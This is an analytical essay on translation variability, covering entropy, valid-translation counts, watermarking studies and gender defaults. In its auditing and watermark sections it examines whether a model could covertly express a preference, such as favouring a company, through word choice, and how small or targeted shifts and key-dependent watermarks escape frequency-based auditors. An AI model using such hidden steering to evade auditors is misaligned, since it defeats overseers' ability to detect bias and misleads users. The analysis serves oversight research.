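Conditional entropy holds the source fixed and measures the variation in the target. Gross and colleagues hold the target fixed and count changes to the source, so their measure is closer in spirit to H(S|T), the uncertainty about the source that remains for someone who has only the translation. Ghazvininejad and Knight estimated that quantity for Spanish and English from the identity

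H(S | T) = H(T | S) + H(S) − H(T)

The paper's estimate of 0.29 bits per character comes from adding the first term, 0.42, to the compression figure for Spanish, 1.26, and subtracting the one for English, 1.39. Using the human players' figure of 1.25 for English instead would give 0.43.

The score from Gross and colleagues isn't in ordinary bits, even as a measure of what the translation loses. Several replacements can leave the same sentence unchanged, so the Pᵢ values don't have to add up to 1, whereas probabilities in an entropy formula must. The 9.5 for French to English doesn't indicate how many ways a French sentence can be translated into English.

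## How many translations are correct, and how they differ

We can't tell from a count of bits which wordings a competent reader would accept. Zoph and colleagues print eleven human translations of one Chinese sentence. One translator wrote "Last week's fight took at least 12 lives", and another wrote "At least 12 died in the battle last week". All eleven are different, and the differences fall into a few kinds.

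| Kind of difference | How the eleven translations differ |
|---|---|
| Synonym | Seven have "fighting", three "battle" and one "fight" |
| Word order | Five begin with the dead, five with the fighting and one with "last week" |
| Voice | Two have the passive "were killed" and two the active "killed" |
| Emphasis | Four have the plain "died", while three mention lives taken or lost |
| Added or dropped detail | "Battle" suggests a single engagement; one translation omits "at least" |

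Many of these choices are independent, so they combine into sentences that none of the eleven translators wrote. After "At least 12", a translator can write "people", "persons" or nothing, then "died", "were killed" or "lost their lives", and then "in the fighting last week", "in last week's fighting", "in the battle last week" or "in last week's battle". These options give 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 sentences, and the eleven translators wrote only five of them.

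The translation without "at least" turns a minimum into an exact figure. A strict judge would leave it out of the valid set, even though a human translator wrote it.

### Why translators differ

Ott and colleagues separate variation that belongs to the task from variation caused by faulty data. Most of the first kind is paraphrase, where several translations have the same meaning. Translators can be more or less literal, choose the active or the passive, and in some languages leave out small words such as articles. One choice can also force others. For the English question "Should this election be decided two months after we stopped voting?", the French reference has *cette élection*, while the model's sample has *ce choix* ("this choice"). Because *élection* is feminine and *choix* is masculine, *devrait-elle* has to become *devrait-il* later in the sentence. Ott and colleagues consider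 the sample valid, although it shares so few phrases with the reference that it gets a low BLEU score.

Underspecification is different, because the source omits something the target language must state, such as gender, tense or number. The English "brother", which could become *gege* or *didi* in Mandarin, is one case. The possible translations differ in meaning, and the sentence alone gives no reason to prefer one. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle (2024), in *Detecting and Translating Language Ambiguity with Multilingual LLMs*, give the example of "proposal", which in Dutch is *voorstel* for a plan and *aanzoek* for an offer of marriage. They also examined ambiguous English sentences that their detection method had misclassified, and found that 45 percent of the Italian translations and 51 percent of the Persian ones had lost the ambiguity. They judged that Italian could have preserved it in most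 of the Italian cases, but they attributed none of the Persian losses to the translation model. They made all these judgements themselves on a small, selected sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Ott and colleagues also mention translators who simplify a text or add cultural context, for instance by explaining that the Élysée is the French president's office. Whether such an addition is correct depends on the readers.

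Some pairs in the training corpus are faulty. Their targets translate only part of the source, contain information the source lacks, or are in the wrong language. These pairs increase the measured entropy of the corpus without adding any correct translations, which is another reason a model's loss may overstate a translator's freedom.

### Ten translators and ten thousand samples

To see how far translators differ, Ott and colleagues took 500 English sentences from each of two standard test sets, one for French and one for German, and had ten people translate every sentence. They then compared these translations with their models' output. The French output from beam search scored 41.6 BLEU against the single reference supplied with the test set and 81.5 against the ten new references. The same output scored higher because, with ten references, it was much more likely that some translator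 had used the same phrases.

Ott and colleagues also used the English–French model to sample 10,000 translations of each sentence in a separate validation set. On average, these covered only 24.9 percent of the probability the model assigned to all possible outputs. Much of the model's probability may lie on poor translations. Measured against the most similar human translation, a typical sample scored 39 BLEU, while a typical result from beam search with a width of 5 scored 66. The 24.9 percent therefore indicates how widely this model spreads its probability, but not how many translations are correct.

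*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) used the same German references with a different translation system, Opus-MT, and found that its samples varied less than the human translations. In a sentence about companies that had "reacted cautiously" to hiring, the ten translators rendered the phrase in six ways, including *zurückhaltend reagiert* ("reacted with restraint") and *mit Vorsicht reagiert* ("reacted with caution"). All ten of the model's samples used *vorsichtig reagiert*. The two studies measured variation differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

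Newer models may vary little even where people vary a lot. Giulianelli and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, varied more than people did in stories and conversation. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 13 languages. They report that limited variety in open-ended text was pervasive, though uneven. Variety was related to how well a model knew the language, as measured on a translation benchmark, and they describe this as a trade-off between performance and diversity.

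### Counting the valid set

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to write out every correct translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. Their annotators typed English alternatives for short phrases and combined them into longer ones. In a Spanish example, *primer ministro* can be translated as "prime minister", "PM", "head of government" or "premier", and any of these can follow "the Italian" or come before "of Italy". The software stored the alternatives as a network in which each path from start to finish is a complete translation.

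In two or two and a half hours on a sentence, one annotator produced a median of 1.5 million translations for Arabic and 5.2 million for Chinese. Dreyer and Marcu then merged all the annotators' networks so that phrases from one could combine with phrases from another, which raised the medians to 210 billion and 850 billion.

These totals depend heavily on who writes the translations and what text they work from. Annotators who worked from the Chinese text produced a median of 100,000 translations each. Native English speakers who worked from a good English translation, with three others for inspiration, produced 7.8 billion. But they were paraphrasing a translation, so they could have kept its mistakes or drifted from the Chinese.

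Some of the paths are probably wrong. Dreyer and Marcu had three judges check the grammar of the 1,836 paths closest to real human and machine translations, and 90 percent were acceptable to at least one judge. The check didn't cover meaning, or the billions of paths that didn't resemble any real translation. The networks also missed so many translations that, even with billions of paths, a new translator is likely to write something they don't contain. Rewriting an independent human translation to match the nearest path took edits equal to 19 percent of its length for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese. About half of the edits involved small optional words, obvious equivalents such as "this" for "that", and spelling.

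A Czech project had a similar result. *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool for specifying large numbers of translations compactly. The released dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), contains 15,431,447 Czech translations of 50 English sentences, or about 300,000 for each. Three annotators, with up to two hours each, produced 350, 3,192 and 67,936 translations of a 14-word sentence about a councillor who, despite being a political veteran, "responded similarly". Only 8 translations were on all three lists, and 172 were on two. Because the lists overlap so little, they probably contain only a small part of the valid set. However, fewer translations would be acceptable in a longer text, where many would be odd because of their style or the order in which they present information.

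A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so these counts can be compared with the entropy estimates. The 210 billion English translations of a typical Arabic sentence allow at most about 38 bits, which is within the 32 to 72 bits estimated from the guessing game with Spanish and English. But if the best guess of 63 bits is roughly right for sentences like these, translators must have at least 2⁶³ wordings to choose from, and the network contains only a tiny fraction of them. The comparison is loose because the languages and genres differ and because some of what translators write is wrong.

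Premise 3, that few acceptable outputs remain, is therefore false if "few" refers to the number of texts. It can be true only if it means that the acceptable texts differ little in ways relevant to a model's preferences.

### Translation compared with stories and conversation

Translations vary, but the same data show that they vary less than most other writing. Giulianelli and colleagues compared four tasks: translating a sentence, simplifying one, writing a story from a prompt and replying in a conversation. For each input, they had at least five texts written by people and measured how much pairs of them differed in words, grammatical structure and meaning. To compare meaning, they used a language model to turn each sentence into a vector and measured the angle between vectors.

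Translations and simplifications varied little overall. Replies in conversation varied most on all three measures, while stories had similar grammar but differed widely in words and content. Giulianelli and colleagues attribute this to the writer's purpose. Translation "defines the communicative goal almost unequivocally", whereas a person replying to a remark may want to agree, object or ask a question.

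They also split the human writers into two groups and compared the groups' patterns of variation. For translation, these patterns were more alike in meaning than in form, and for stories the reverse was true. This is some indirect evidence that a source text fixes meaning more tightly than wording. It is indirect because the test compares how much each group varied, not what its members meant. The software they name for measuring grammar and meaning is designed for English, so if they applied it to the German translations, those measurements are less reliable than those for stories and conversation.

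### More than one way to be correct

Even when the meaning is clear, a translator may have to choose between preserving the information in the source (accuracy) and writing naturally in the target language (fluency). *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) gives three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book".

| Main verb | Accuracy | Fluency |
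|---|---|---|
| *gab* ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| *habe … ausgestellt* ("have issued") | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| *stellte … aus* ("issued", in a tense typical of formal writing) | 25.0 | 23.0 |

None of the three is best on both scores. Lim and colleagues explain why this should be common by using probabilities. If a translation is accurate, the source should be easy to recover from it, so they measure accuracy by P(s | t), the probability of the source given the target. They measure fluency by P(t), the probability of the target on its own. Bayes' rule connects the two:

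log P(t | s) = log P(s | t) + log P(t) − log P(s)

The last term is the same for every translation of a given source. The left side is also nearly constant among good translations that are about equally probable given the source, so a gain in fluency must come with a loss of accuracy.

In three collections of human and machine translations, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated across the different translations of most source sentences. When all the sentences were pooled, the correlation was positive, between 0.63 and 0.69. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when the groups are combined. It may be partly because some sentences are easier to translate, so their translations do well on both measures.

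Human ratings, available for two of the collections, also showed the trade-off within most sentences. But the sentences with a strong trade-off in the ratings were not the ones with a strong trade-off in the probabilities, so the two probabilities capture only part of what people mean by accuracy and fluency. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) offers a proof that no single score can fully describe both the accuracy and the naturalness of a system's translations, and recommends plotting the two separately.

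Which translations are correct depends on what the translation is for. Lim and colleagues note that accuracy matters more in legal texts, while fluency may take priority in informal conversation. *From Jiří Levý's model of translatorial decision-making to Optimality Theory* (Duběda, 2024) describes legal translation using constraints instead of absolute rules, so a translator may violate one constraint when it conflicts with another.

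Technical writing tends to have fewer correct translations. A maintenance manual has to use the same name for a part each time, so the translator chooses the name only once, even if the part occurs 200 times. A client's glossary may remove that choice too. Numbers, units and warnings leave the translator few choices, and there is seldom any reason to vary the style.

A translator of a poem may want to keep its rhyme, metre, imagery and a pun, but usually can't keep them all. Different translators sacrifice different things, and readers may accept many of the results, though readers who insisted on every feature might accept none. Translations of scripture can also vary widely, although their readers often care a great deal about exact meaning. *Targum* (2026), a corpus of 651 New Testament translations, reports a median similarity of 0.531 between two translations in the same language, on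 a scale where 1 means identical text. The score is based on the number of edits needed to turn a chapter of one into the same chapter of the other. By a separate measure, translations in the same language were highly similar in meaning. No study seems to have compared the number of valid translations for technical and literary texts, so the difference between them is inferred from these considerations rather than measured directly.

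### Choices that depend on earlier choices

*Translation as a Decision Process* (1967, reprinted in 2012), an essay by the Czech scholar Jiří Levý, fits these findings well. It compares a translator's work to a series of moves in a game. At each move, the translator chooses from a set of possible solutions, which Levý calls a paradigm. The number of solutions in the set can often be defined exactly.

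Bertolt Brecht's play *Der gute Mensch von Sezuan* has appeared in English as *The Good Woman of Setzuan* and *The Good Person of Szechwan*. *Mensch* means a human being of either sex, so "woman" reveals the character's sex, which the German title doesn't, while "person" is closer in meaning but less idiomatic. The translator's choice influences how the same word should be translated in the dialogue. Similarly, the tokens a translation model chooses depend on earlier ones.

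W. V. Quine went further in *Word and Object* (1960), arguing that two complete translation manuals could fit everything a language's speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing doesn't settle it because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

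Quine's thesis gives a translation model little extra freedom. His linguist begins without a dictionary or any established way of translating the language, whereas a model learns from a corpus whose translators already share one. Quine asks whether any fact makes our usual translation manual the uniquely right one. But the valid set depends only on what competent judges accept, and they use the usual manual, so none of them would accept "an undetached rabbit part ran past" in a children's story.

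### What the source fixes

The uncertainty about a translation can be divided exactly into a part for meaning and a part for wording. Suppose a judge sorts all possible targets into groups with the same meaning, and let M be the group a target belongs to. Then

H(T | S) = H(M | S) + H(T | S, M)

The first term on the right is how much the source leaves open about the meaning. The second is how much remains open about the wording once the meaning is settled.

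If the eleven English translations are equally likely, choosing one takes log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. If the judge separates the version without "at least" from the other ten, meaning accounts for only 0.44 of those bits and wording for the other 3.02. On this sorting, premise 1 is close to true of the meaning and false of the wording. This is only an illustration, because eleven translations are far too few to estimate the real entropy.

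However, how the translations divide by meaning depends on who is judging. In five of the ten versions with "at least", the people "were killed", the fighting "killed" them or it "took" their lives. In the other five, they "died" or "lost their lives". Someone who treats this as a difference in meaning would sort the translations into three groups, and meaning would then account for 1.35 of the 3.46 bits. The two kinds of wording are interchangeable for most readers of a short news item, but they might not be in a dispute over who was responsible for the deaths.

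## When variation becomes freedom to choose

Having many correct translations available doesn't by itself give a model a choice. A fair die has six possible results, but each must come up a sixth of the time, so nobody can make it favour one number without making it unfair. A model would be similarly constrained if it had to produce each translation exactly as often as human translators do. It is free to choose only where the standard for acceptable output is less strict than that.

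### Four quantities that can come apart

"Variation" in translation can mean the entropy of human translations, which measures how much translators differ on the same source, or the entropy of a model's output, which measures how much its translations differ across repeated runs on the same source. Neither determines how much variation a checker will accept, or how much the accepted translations differ in their consequences.

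Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", so *O bir doktor* can become "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". Suppose that translators who see only this sentence choose each pronoun half of the time, and that a model always writes "he". The entropy of this choice is 1 bit for the translators and zero for the model. Both pronouns were open to the model, since the source doesn't specify one and a reader who doesn't know the doctor would accept either, but something led it to choose "he" every time. Zero output entropy therefore doesn't show that a model had nothing to decide.

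A model that always refers to a doctor as "he" may prefer to present doctors as men, or it may give "he" a probability of just 51 percent and choose it through greedy decoding. Output entropy is zero in both cases. A strong preference tends to lower output entropy, because it leads the model to make similar choices in the same way.

| Case | Human entropy | Model's output entropy | What the checker accepts | Difference in consequences |
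|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Begin" or "start", sampled evenly | 1 bit | 1 bit | Both | Almost none |
| "He" or "she", always "he" | 1 bit | 0 | Both | May give a person's sex wrongly |
| Two names for a part, one of them in the client's glossary | 1 bit without the glossary | 0 | One | May send a mechanic to the wrong part |
| A dose, for a patient who can't read the source | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Many | Possibly grave |

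In the last case, translators agree and the model agrees with them, yet the patient would accept a different number.

Output slack is the freedom to choose between outputs that are equally acceptable under the tolerance. A model can use it to act on a preference only if those outputs differ in a way that is relevant to the preference. Neither condition is defined in terms of entropy, and a single bit is enough to choose between two texts with very different effects. Whether low entropy among human translations limits a preference therefore depends on how closely the model has to follow the human translators.

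### Matching human frequencies leaves no slack

Consider one source, and write p(t) for the share of human translators who would render it as target t. Write q(t) for the probability the model gives to t. The model's expected cross-entropy loss on human translations is

L(q) = −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)]

This is the earlier split of a model's loss into entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence, written out for one source. Training can't change H(p), and a short proof shows that the divergence has only one minimum. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, and the two sides are equal only when x = 1. Setting x = q(t)/p(t), multiplying by p(t) and adding over all the targets that translators use gives

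Σ p(t) ln [q(t) / p(t)] ≤ Σ q(t) − Σ p(t) ≤ 0

The left side is −D(p‖q) multiplied by ln 2. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q(t) equals p(t) for every target, so the human distribution is the only best possible model. Bengio and colleagues ask for this uniqueness in a training objective, except that here the unique solution is a whole set of probabilities rather than one answer.

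Suppose 50 percent of translators choose one wording, 30 percent a second and 20 percent a third. The entropy of their choices is 1.49 bits, which is also the loss of a model that assigns the same probabilities. If the model swapped the probabilities of the last two wordings, its loss would rise to 1.54 bits, even though a reader might consider all three wordings equally good.

The proof doesn't depend on how many translations are valid. If a source has a million correct translations, human usage fixes the probability that the best model gives each one. High human entropy therefore doesn't refute the expression claim, because a model that had to match human frequencies for every source would have no slack at any level of entropy. But this conclusion applies only to a model that reaches the minimum and whose users receive samples from its probabilities. Real translation systems usually meet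 neither condition.

### How slack gets in

The first departure from human variation occurs because the model returns a single text. Suppose 49 percent of translators call a product "faulty" in a certain sentence and 51 percent call it "imperfect". A model that matches these proportions exactly will write "imperfect" every time under greedy decoding. Reversing the two probabilities raises the loss on human translations by only 0.0012 bits at this word, but greedy decoding then gives every user "faulty" instead.

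Training slack is how far a model may fall short of the best achievable training score and still survive training. No developer would reject a model over a shortfall of 0.0012 bits at one word. When two options are nearly tied, very little training slack can give the model complete control over which one greedy decoding or beam search chooses. It gives the model much less control when one option is far ahead, because the model would have to move a lot of probability to change which one is chosen.

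Readers don't need a model to choose each translation as often as humans do, either. Ott and colleagues had three professional translators blindly compare their English–French model's beam search output with human reference translations. The translators preferred the model's version in 46.4 percent of comparisons and the human one in 42.0 percent, and rated the rest equal. They were less accepting of the German model, choosing the human version 80 percent of the time. But they were judging quality, and the variety across many outputs hardly affected their choices. Beam search doesn't reproduce the variety of human translations. When Ott and colleagues matched each output to the most similar of ten human translations, 200 beam search outputs matched an average of 5.0 of the ten, while 200 samples matched 7.4.

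Training can introduce the same kind of tolerance. Instead of asking a model to predict human translations, developers may score its own translations and reward the good ones. The expected reward is

Σ q(t) R(t)

where R(t) is the reward for target t. Suppose every translation above a certain quality score earns the full reward. Any division of probability among those translations is then optimal, including one that always produces the translation most favourable to some company. A finer score would break some of the ties, though small differences in an automatic score may have little to do with quality.

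Developers often add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. This makes the optimum unique again, but translations with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had in the earlier version. If the earlier version tended to favour the company when choosing among them, the new version will too.

### How much text gives a lean away

The loss and the reward act during training. After deployment, a preference could still be limited by the risk of discovery. Suppose an auditor knows that translators use a certain word at a rate p wherever it is an option, and suspects that a model uses it at a higher rate q. Each time the option comes up, the model's choice gives the auditor some evidence. The average amount is

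D(q‖p) = q log₂ (q/p) + (1 − q) log₂ [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Ten bits of evidence mean that the observed choices are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable under the suspected rate as under the human rate. An auditor who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a lean would now consider the lean about as likely as not.

| Human rate | Model's rate | Bits per occurrence | Occurrences needed for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
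| 50% | 60% | 0.029 | 344 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.244 | 41 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.00029 | About 34,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0056 | About 1,770 |

A shift of ten percentage points can be detected about eight times sooner when translators almost never use the word than when they use it half the time. A shift of one point can be detected about twenty times sooner. The training loss shows a similar pattern, although it averages over human choices instead of the model's. It rises by 0.029 bits per occurrence when the rate moves from 50 to 60 percent and by 0.117 bits when it moves from 1 to 11 percent.

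This is the best support for the expression claim, and it holds even if the valid set is large and the model can produce unusual wordings. Where the source nearly determines a word, a model that departs from the usual choice often enough to matter will stand out in a modest amount of text. Where the source leaves the word open, a preference can go unnoticed for longer, but a service that translates millions of sentences would soon produce 344 examples. A model could keep a preference hidden by making smaller shifts, but the preference would then have less effect.

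All of this assumes that the auditor knows how often human translators use each wording. These frequencies are hard to establish because they vary with the subject, the genre and the rest of the sentence, and most sentences have only one human translation or none. Even ten translations per sentence are too few, since a wording that half of all translators use could easily appear in three of them, or seven. The auditor can pool similar sentences, but someone then has to decide which sentences are similar. Beam search, a decoding method, also causes departures from human frequencies that don't reflect a preference.

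The auditor also has to count the right sentences. Suppose a model raises its use of a mild word from 50 to 60 percent only in sentences about one company, and these account for 100 of the word's 10,000 occurrences. Counting the 100 sentences gives about 2.9 bits of evidence. Counting all 10,000 shows a rate of 50.1 percent, which gives about 0.03 bits in total. Testing many words for an unknown lean also increases the risk of a false alarm. For each word tested, a model with no lean has up to a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing 10 bits of apparent evidence for a suspected rate. An auditor who tests a thousand words may therefore get a false alarm, and would need more text to rule it out.

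### Watermarking as a deliberate lean

Companies have good reason to steer the wording of machine translations, because it lets them add a watermark, a statistical pattern they can use to recognise the text later. The company favours some wordings over near-equivalents according to a secret rule, then tests for an excess of the favoured ones. This resembles a model choosing wordings by its own preferences, except that the investigator knows the rule. If the pattern is easy to find and the translations remain good, the system must have had some freedom to choose its wording.

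Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, applied the idea to Google's translation system to keep its output out of its future training data. In the parallel text the team had collected from the web, translation plug-ins had produced 50.6 percent of the Tagalog–English material and 44.5 percent of the Hindi–English.

Their system generated 100 alternative translations of each sentence. A hash function turned each alternative into a fixed but random-looking string of ones and zeros. The system then favoured translations whose strings contained many ones, while counting the estimated loss of quality against them. About half of the digits should be ones for ordinary text, so a document with significantly more probably came from the system.

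The method lowered BLEU by 0.2 points and correctly identified 85 percent of watermarked French text, measured in words, and more than 90 percent of Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The test allowed for about 5 percent false alarms. The method didn't need much text, since the documents averaged 30 sentences in French and about 10 in Hindi and Turkish. When Venugopal and colleagues hashed sequences of three to five words so that the mark would survive light editing, the French figure fell to 77 percent.

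But these translations were poor by later standards, with BLEU scores between 12 and 26 before watermarking. Some of the alternatives may have been interchangeable because they were equally bad. Venugopal and colleagues also note that some sentences have only one correct translation, which leaves the method no alternatives to choose from.

### The low-entropy limit

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that works token by token. Before each token, the software uses the previous token and a hash function to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". It raises the model's raw score for every green token by a constant, δ, and then samples as usual. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green and the list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

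z = (G − γT) / √[Tγ(1 − γ)]

With a threshold of z = 4, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should fail the test by chance.

The effect of δ depends on how open the choice is. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the only two possible words are a green one and a red one, and they were equally likely before, the model will choose the green one 88 percent of the time. If the odds were 99 to 1 and the unlikely word is green, its probability rises from 1 percent to 7 percent. If the likely word is green, it already had almost all the probability. Averaged over these two 99-to-1 cases, green words appear 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A text made entirely of even choices would reach the threshold after about 28 tokens, while one made entirely of 99-to-1 choices would need about 3,450.

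This is consistent with the auditor's table, where leans were easier to find in low-entropy choices, because the table kept the shift fixed at ten points. The watermark applies the same push everywhere, which changes the probabilities much less when a word is nearly settled. A stronger push would make the mark easier to detect, but it would also add more words that don't belong. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a strict ban on red words could prevent "Obama" from following "Barack", though it nearly always does.

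They also prove how the mark depends on entropy, using a measure they call spike entropy. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + z′pₖ)

Here z′ is a constant that depends on the watermark's settings. If half of the vocabulary is on the green list, δ = 2, and the average spike entropy is S, a text of T tokens will contain at least 0.88 × T × S green tokens on average. S is lowest, at about 0.57, when one token has all the probability at every step. The guaranteed average is then T/2, the number expected by chance.

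In their experiment, a language model continued news articles for 200 tokens. The continuations averaged an S of 0.807 and 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4 percent of them. It detected all 375 continuations with spike entropy above the lowest quarter. Later work has found the same limit in other constrained tasks. *WaterMod* (2025) reports lower token entropy for mathematics and code than for continuing web text, and *CATMark* (2025) describes how marking confident predictions either harms the code or escapes detection.

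### Recent tests on translation

If a translation can vary only a little, a watermark should fail or damage the text. A direct comparison by Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, at first seems to confirm this. They applied the green-list method to single sentences translated from German into English. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of marked texts that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the test had equal numbers of marked and human translations, the underlying figures imply that the detector flagged 37 percent of the marked ones and 27 percent of the human ones. Translation quality stayed at 87.4 on COMET, a score computed by a neural network.

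Longer texts helped only a little. With passages of 8 to 10 sentences, the green-list method reached an AUROC of 72.1, compared with 99.0 on open-ended news text. AUROC is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen marked text scores higher on the detector than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing would give 50.

But Le and colleagues then got a very different result by steering whole sentences instead of tokens. Their method, SeqMark, generates 50 likely translations of a sentence and turns each into a vector representing its meaning. Good translations of the same sentence have nearly identical vectors, with an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Earlier methods divided the whole space of meanings into favoured and unfavoured regions, so all the good translations tended to fall in the same region. SeqMark subtracts the average vector and uses the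 small differences that remain to separate the translations. It then generates translations until one lands in a favoured region or it runs out of attempts.

| German to English | Unit steered | Detection | Quality without mark | Quality with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, green list | Token | F1 45.7 | COMET 87.4 | COMET 87.4 |
| Single sentences, SeqMark | Sentence | F1 77.1 | COMET 87.4 | COMET 87.1 |
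| 8–10 sentences, green list | Token | AUROC 72.1 | BLEU 39.2 | BLEU 40.7 |
| 8–10 sentences, SeqMark | Sentence | AUROC 100 | BLEU 39.2 | BLEU 39.8 |

On the longer passages, SeqMark's detector found every marked text while falsely flagging no more than 1 percent of human ones. This needs little freedom in each sentence. If half of the regions were favoured, choosing a favoured one would use about one bit per sentence, and the probability that all eight sentences of an unmarked passage would land in favoured regions would be 1 in 256.

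Le and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that token entropies along a single translation tend to understate the entropy of the whole sentence. But by the chain rule of probability, the sum of the token entropies equals the sentence entropy when averaged over translations sampled from the model. It seems more likely that SeqMark makes better use of the same entropy, because a method that picks whole sentences can swap one good translation for another, while favouring a particular token may lead to a poor continuation. A weak token-level mark therefore doesn't show that translation leaves little room for variation, and any figure from watermarking is only a lower limit on that room.

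Other tests vary widely. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) compares 13 watermarks on German–English translation. With a reasoning model from the DeepSeek family, the green-list method scored 82.0 on the same detection measure, compared with 98.6 on open-ended text, and all 13 watermarks scored between 75.8 and 87.1 on translation. The quality figures are less useful, because even the unmarked translations had a BLEU score of only 7.6.

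Watermark detection was much stronger on one dedicated translation system, even though the expression claim ought to hold best for such systems. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) tested that system, NLLB-200, in four directions between English and French or German. Detection F1 was between 98.7 and 99.4 with the stronger of two detectors. Watermarking lowered BLEU by 1.3 points on average, with no loss for English to German and a loss of 3.9 points for French to English. The strength of the watermark, the amount of text per test and the model's spread of probabilities could all explain why detection was so much higher than the 45.7 from Le and colleagues. In *MorphMark* (2025), several watermarks on the same system gave comparable BLEU scores for 400 German sentences.

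*Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that a green-list watermark greatly lowered BLEU scores on translation once it was strong enough to detect reliably. Adding only as many green words as the detection test required gave scores about 30 points higher, close to those of unmarked text, and every marked text was still detected. Le and colleagues object that a reader can easily see the added words, a problem that BLEU scores evidently didn't reflect. These results show how much a translation can vary without lowering an automatic score much, but a careful reader may tolerate less variation.

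### What a checker without the key would see

Detection in all these tests requires inside knowledge. A green-list detector needs the hash function, and SeqMark's also needs the translation model and the source text, because it must regenerate the 50 comparison translations. Venugopal and colleagues aimed for a mark that nobody could find without access to the algorithms. They watermarked all the system's output so that no one could compare marked and unmarked versions.

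An auditor would have difficulty detecting such a scheme by counting words. The green list changes with the preceding token, so a word may be made more likely in one sentence and less likely in the next, and its overall frequency hardly changes. Some watermarks leave every token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. One of these, Unbiased, still scored 84.2 for detection in the test with the DeepSeek model. A translation system can thus match human word frequencies overall while a hidden rule influences individual word choices.

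A model can use fewer word choices to act on a preference than to embed a watermark. A watermark only requires the options to differ, so the choice between "begin" and "start" works as well as the choice between "faulty" and "imperfect". Only the second choice can help a model favor one company, and the model has to choose the word that favors the company whenever its products come up. That consistency further limits the model's freedom, and an auditor who suspects favoritism toward the company can count how often the model chooses the favorable word.

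## What models do with the choices left open

A company that watermarks its translations decides in advance which wordings its system will favour. In ordinary use nobody makes that decision, but the system still has to pick a wording wherever the source allows more than one. Grammatical gender gives the clearest evidence of what it picks, because software can identify the gender used in each translation and tally the results over thousands of sentences.

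### Gender

The English word "developer" doesn't indicate a person's sex. In Italian, a developer is *lo sviluppatore* or *la sviluppatrice*, and adjectives and some verb forms have to agree, so the translator can rarely avoid choosing a gender.

The standard test is WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019. Each sentence contains a profession and a pronoun that gives the person's gender. In one, for example, an analyst consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books". Software finds the word for the profession in the translation, identifies its gender and checks it against the pronoun. The set includes 1,584 sentences in which the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession and another 1,584 in which it contradicts the stereotype.

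Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, used the test on translation from English into Italian. They compared three 7-billion-parameter language models with three encoder–decoder systems they had tested earlier. The language models were Llama 2, a general-purpose model; TowerBase, which is Llama 2 further trained on parallel and single-language text; and TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks.

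| Model | Men, % correct | Women, % correct | Pairs, % with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT (encoder–decoder) | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 (encoder–decoder) | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 |
| mBART (encoder–decoder) | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 |

The last column uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. A model that ignored the pronoun and translated every librarian as a woman would get half of the librarian sentences right, but no pair entirely right. Llama 2 comes fairly close to this. Its accuracy on the two subsets was 64.8 and 40.1 percent. Together with its score on pairs, these figures imply that it got exactly one sentence right in about 79 percent of pairs, probably because it usually wrote the same gender both times.

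These sentences don't leave the model a choice, because the pronoun settles the gender and the wrong form is a mistranslation. The scores show a default strong enough to override the source. To measure that default, Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns with "they", so that either Italian gender was acceptable. The models used masculine forms more often, and instruction tuning reduced this tendency. *ConGA* (2026) reports a similar result for two models, which mostly used masculine forms where the English didn't indicate gender.

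Llama 2 dates from 2023, and stronger models may do better. But Manna and colleagues also show that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated a male housekeeper as the feminine *la governante* and a female farmer as the masculine *il contadino*.

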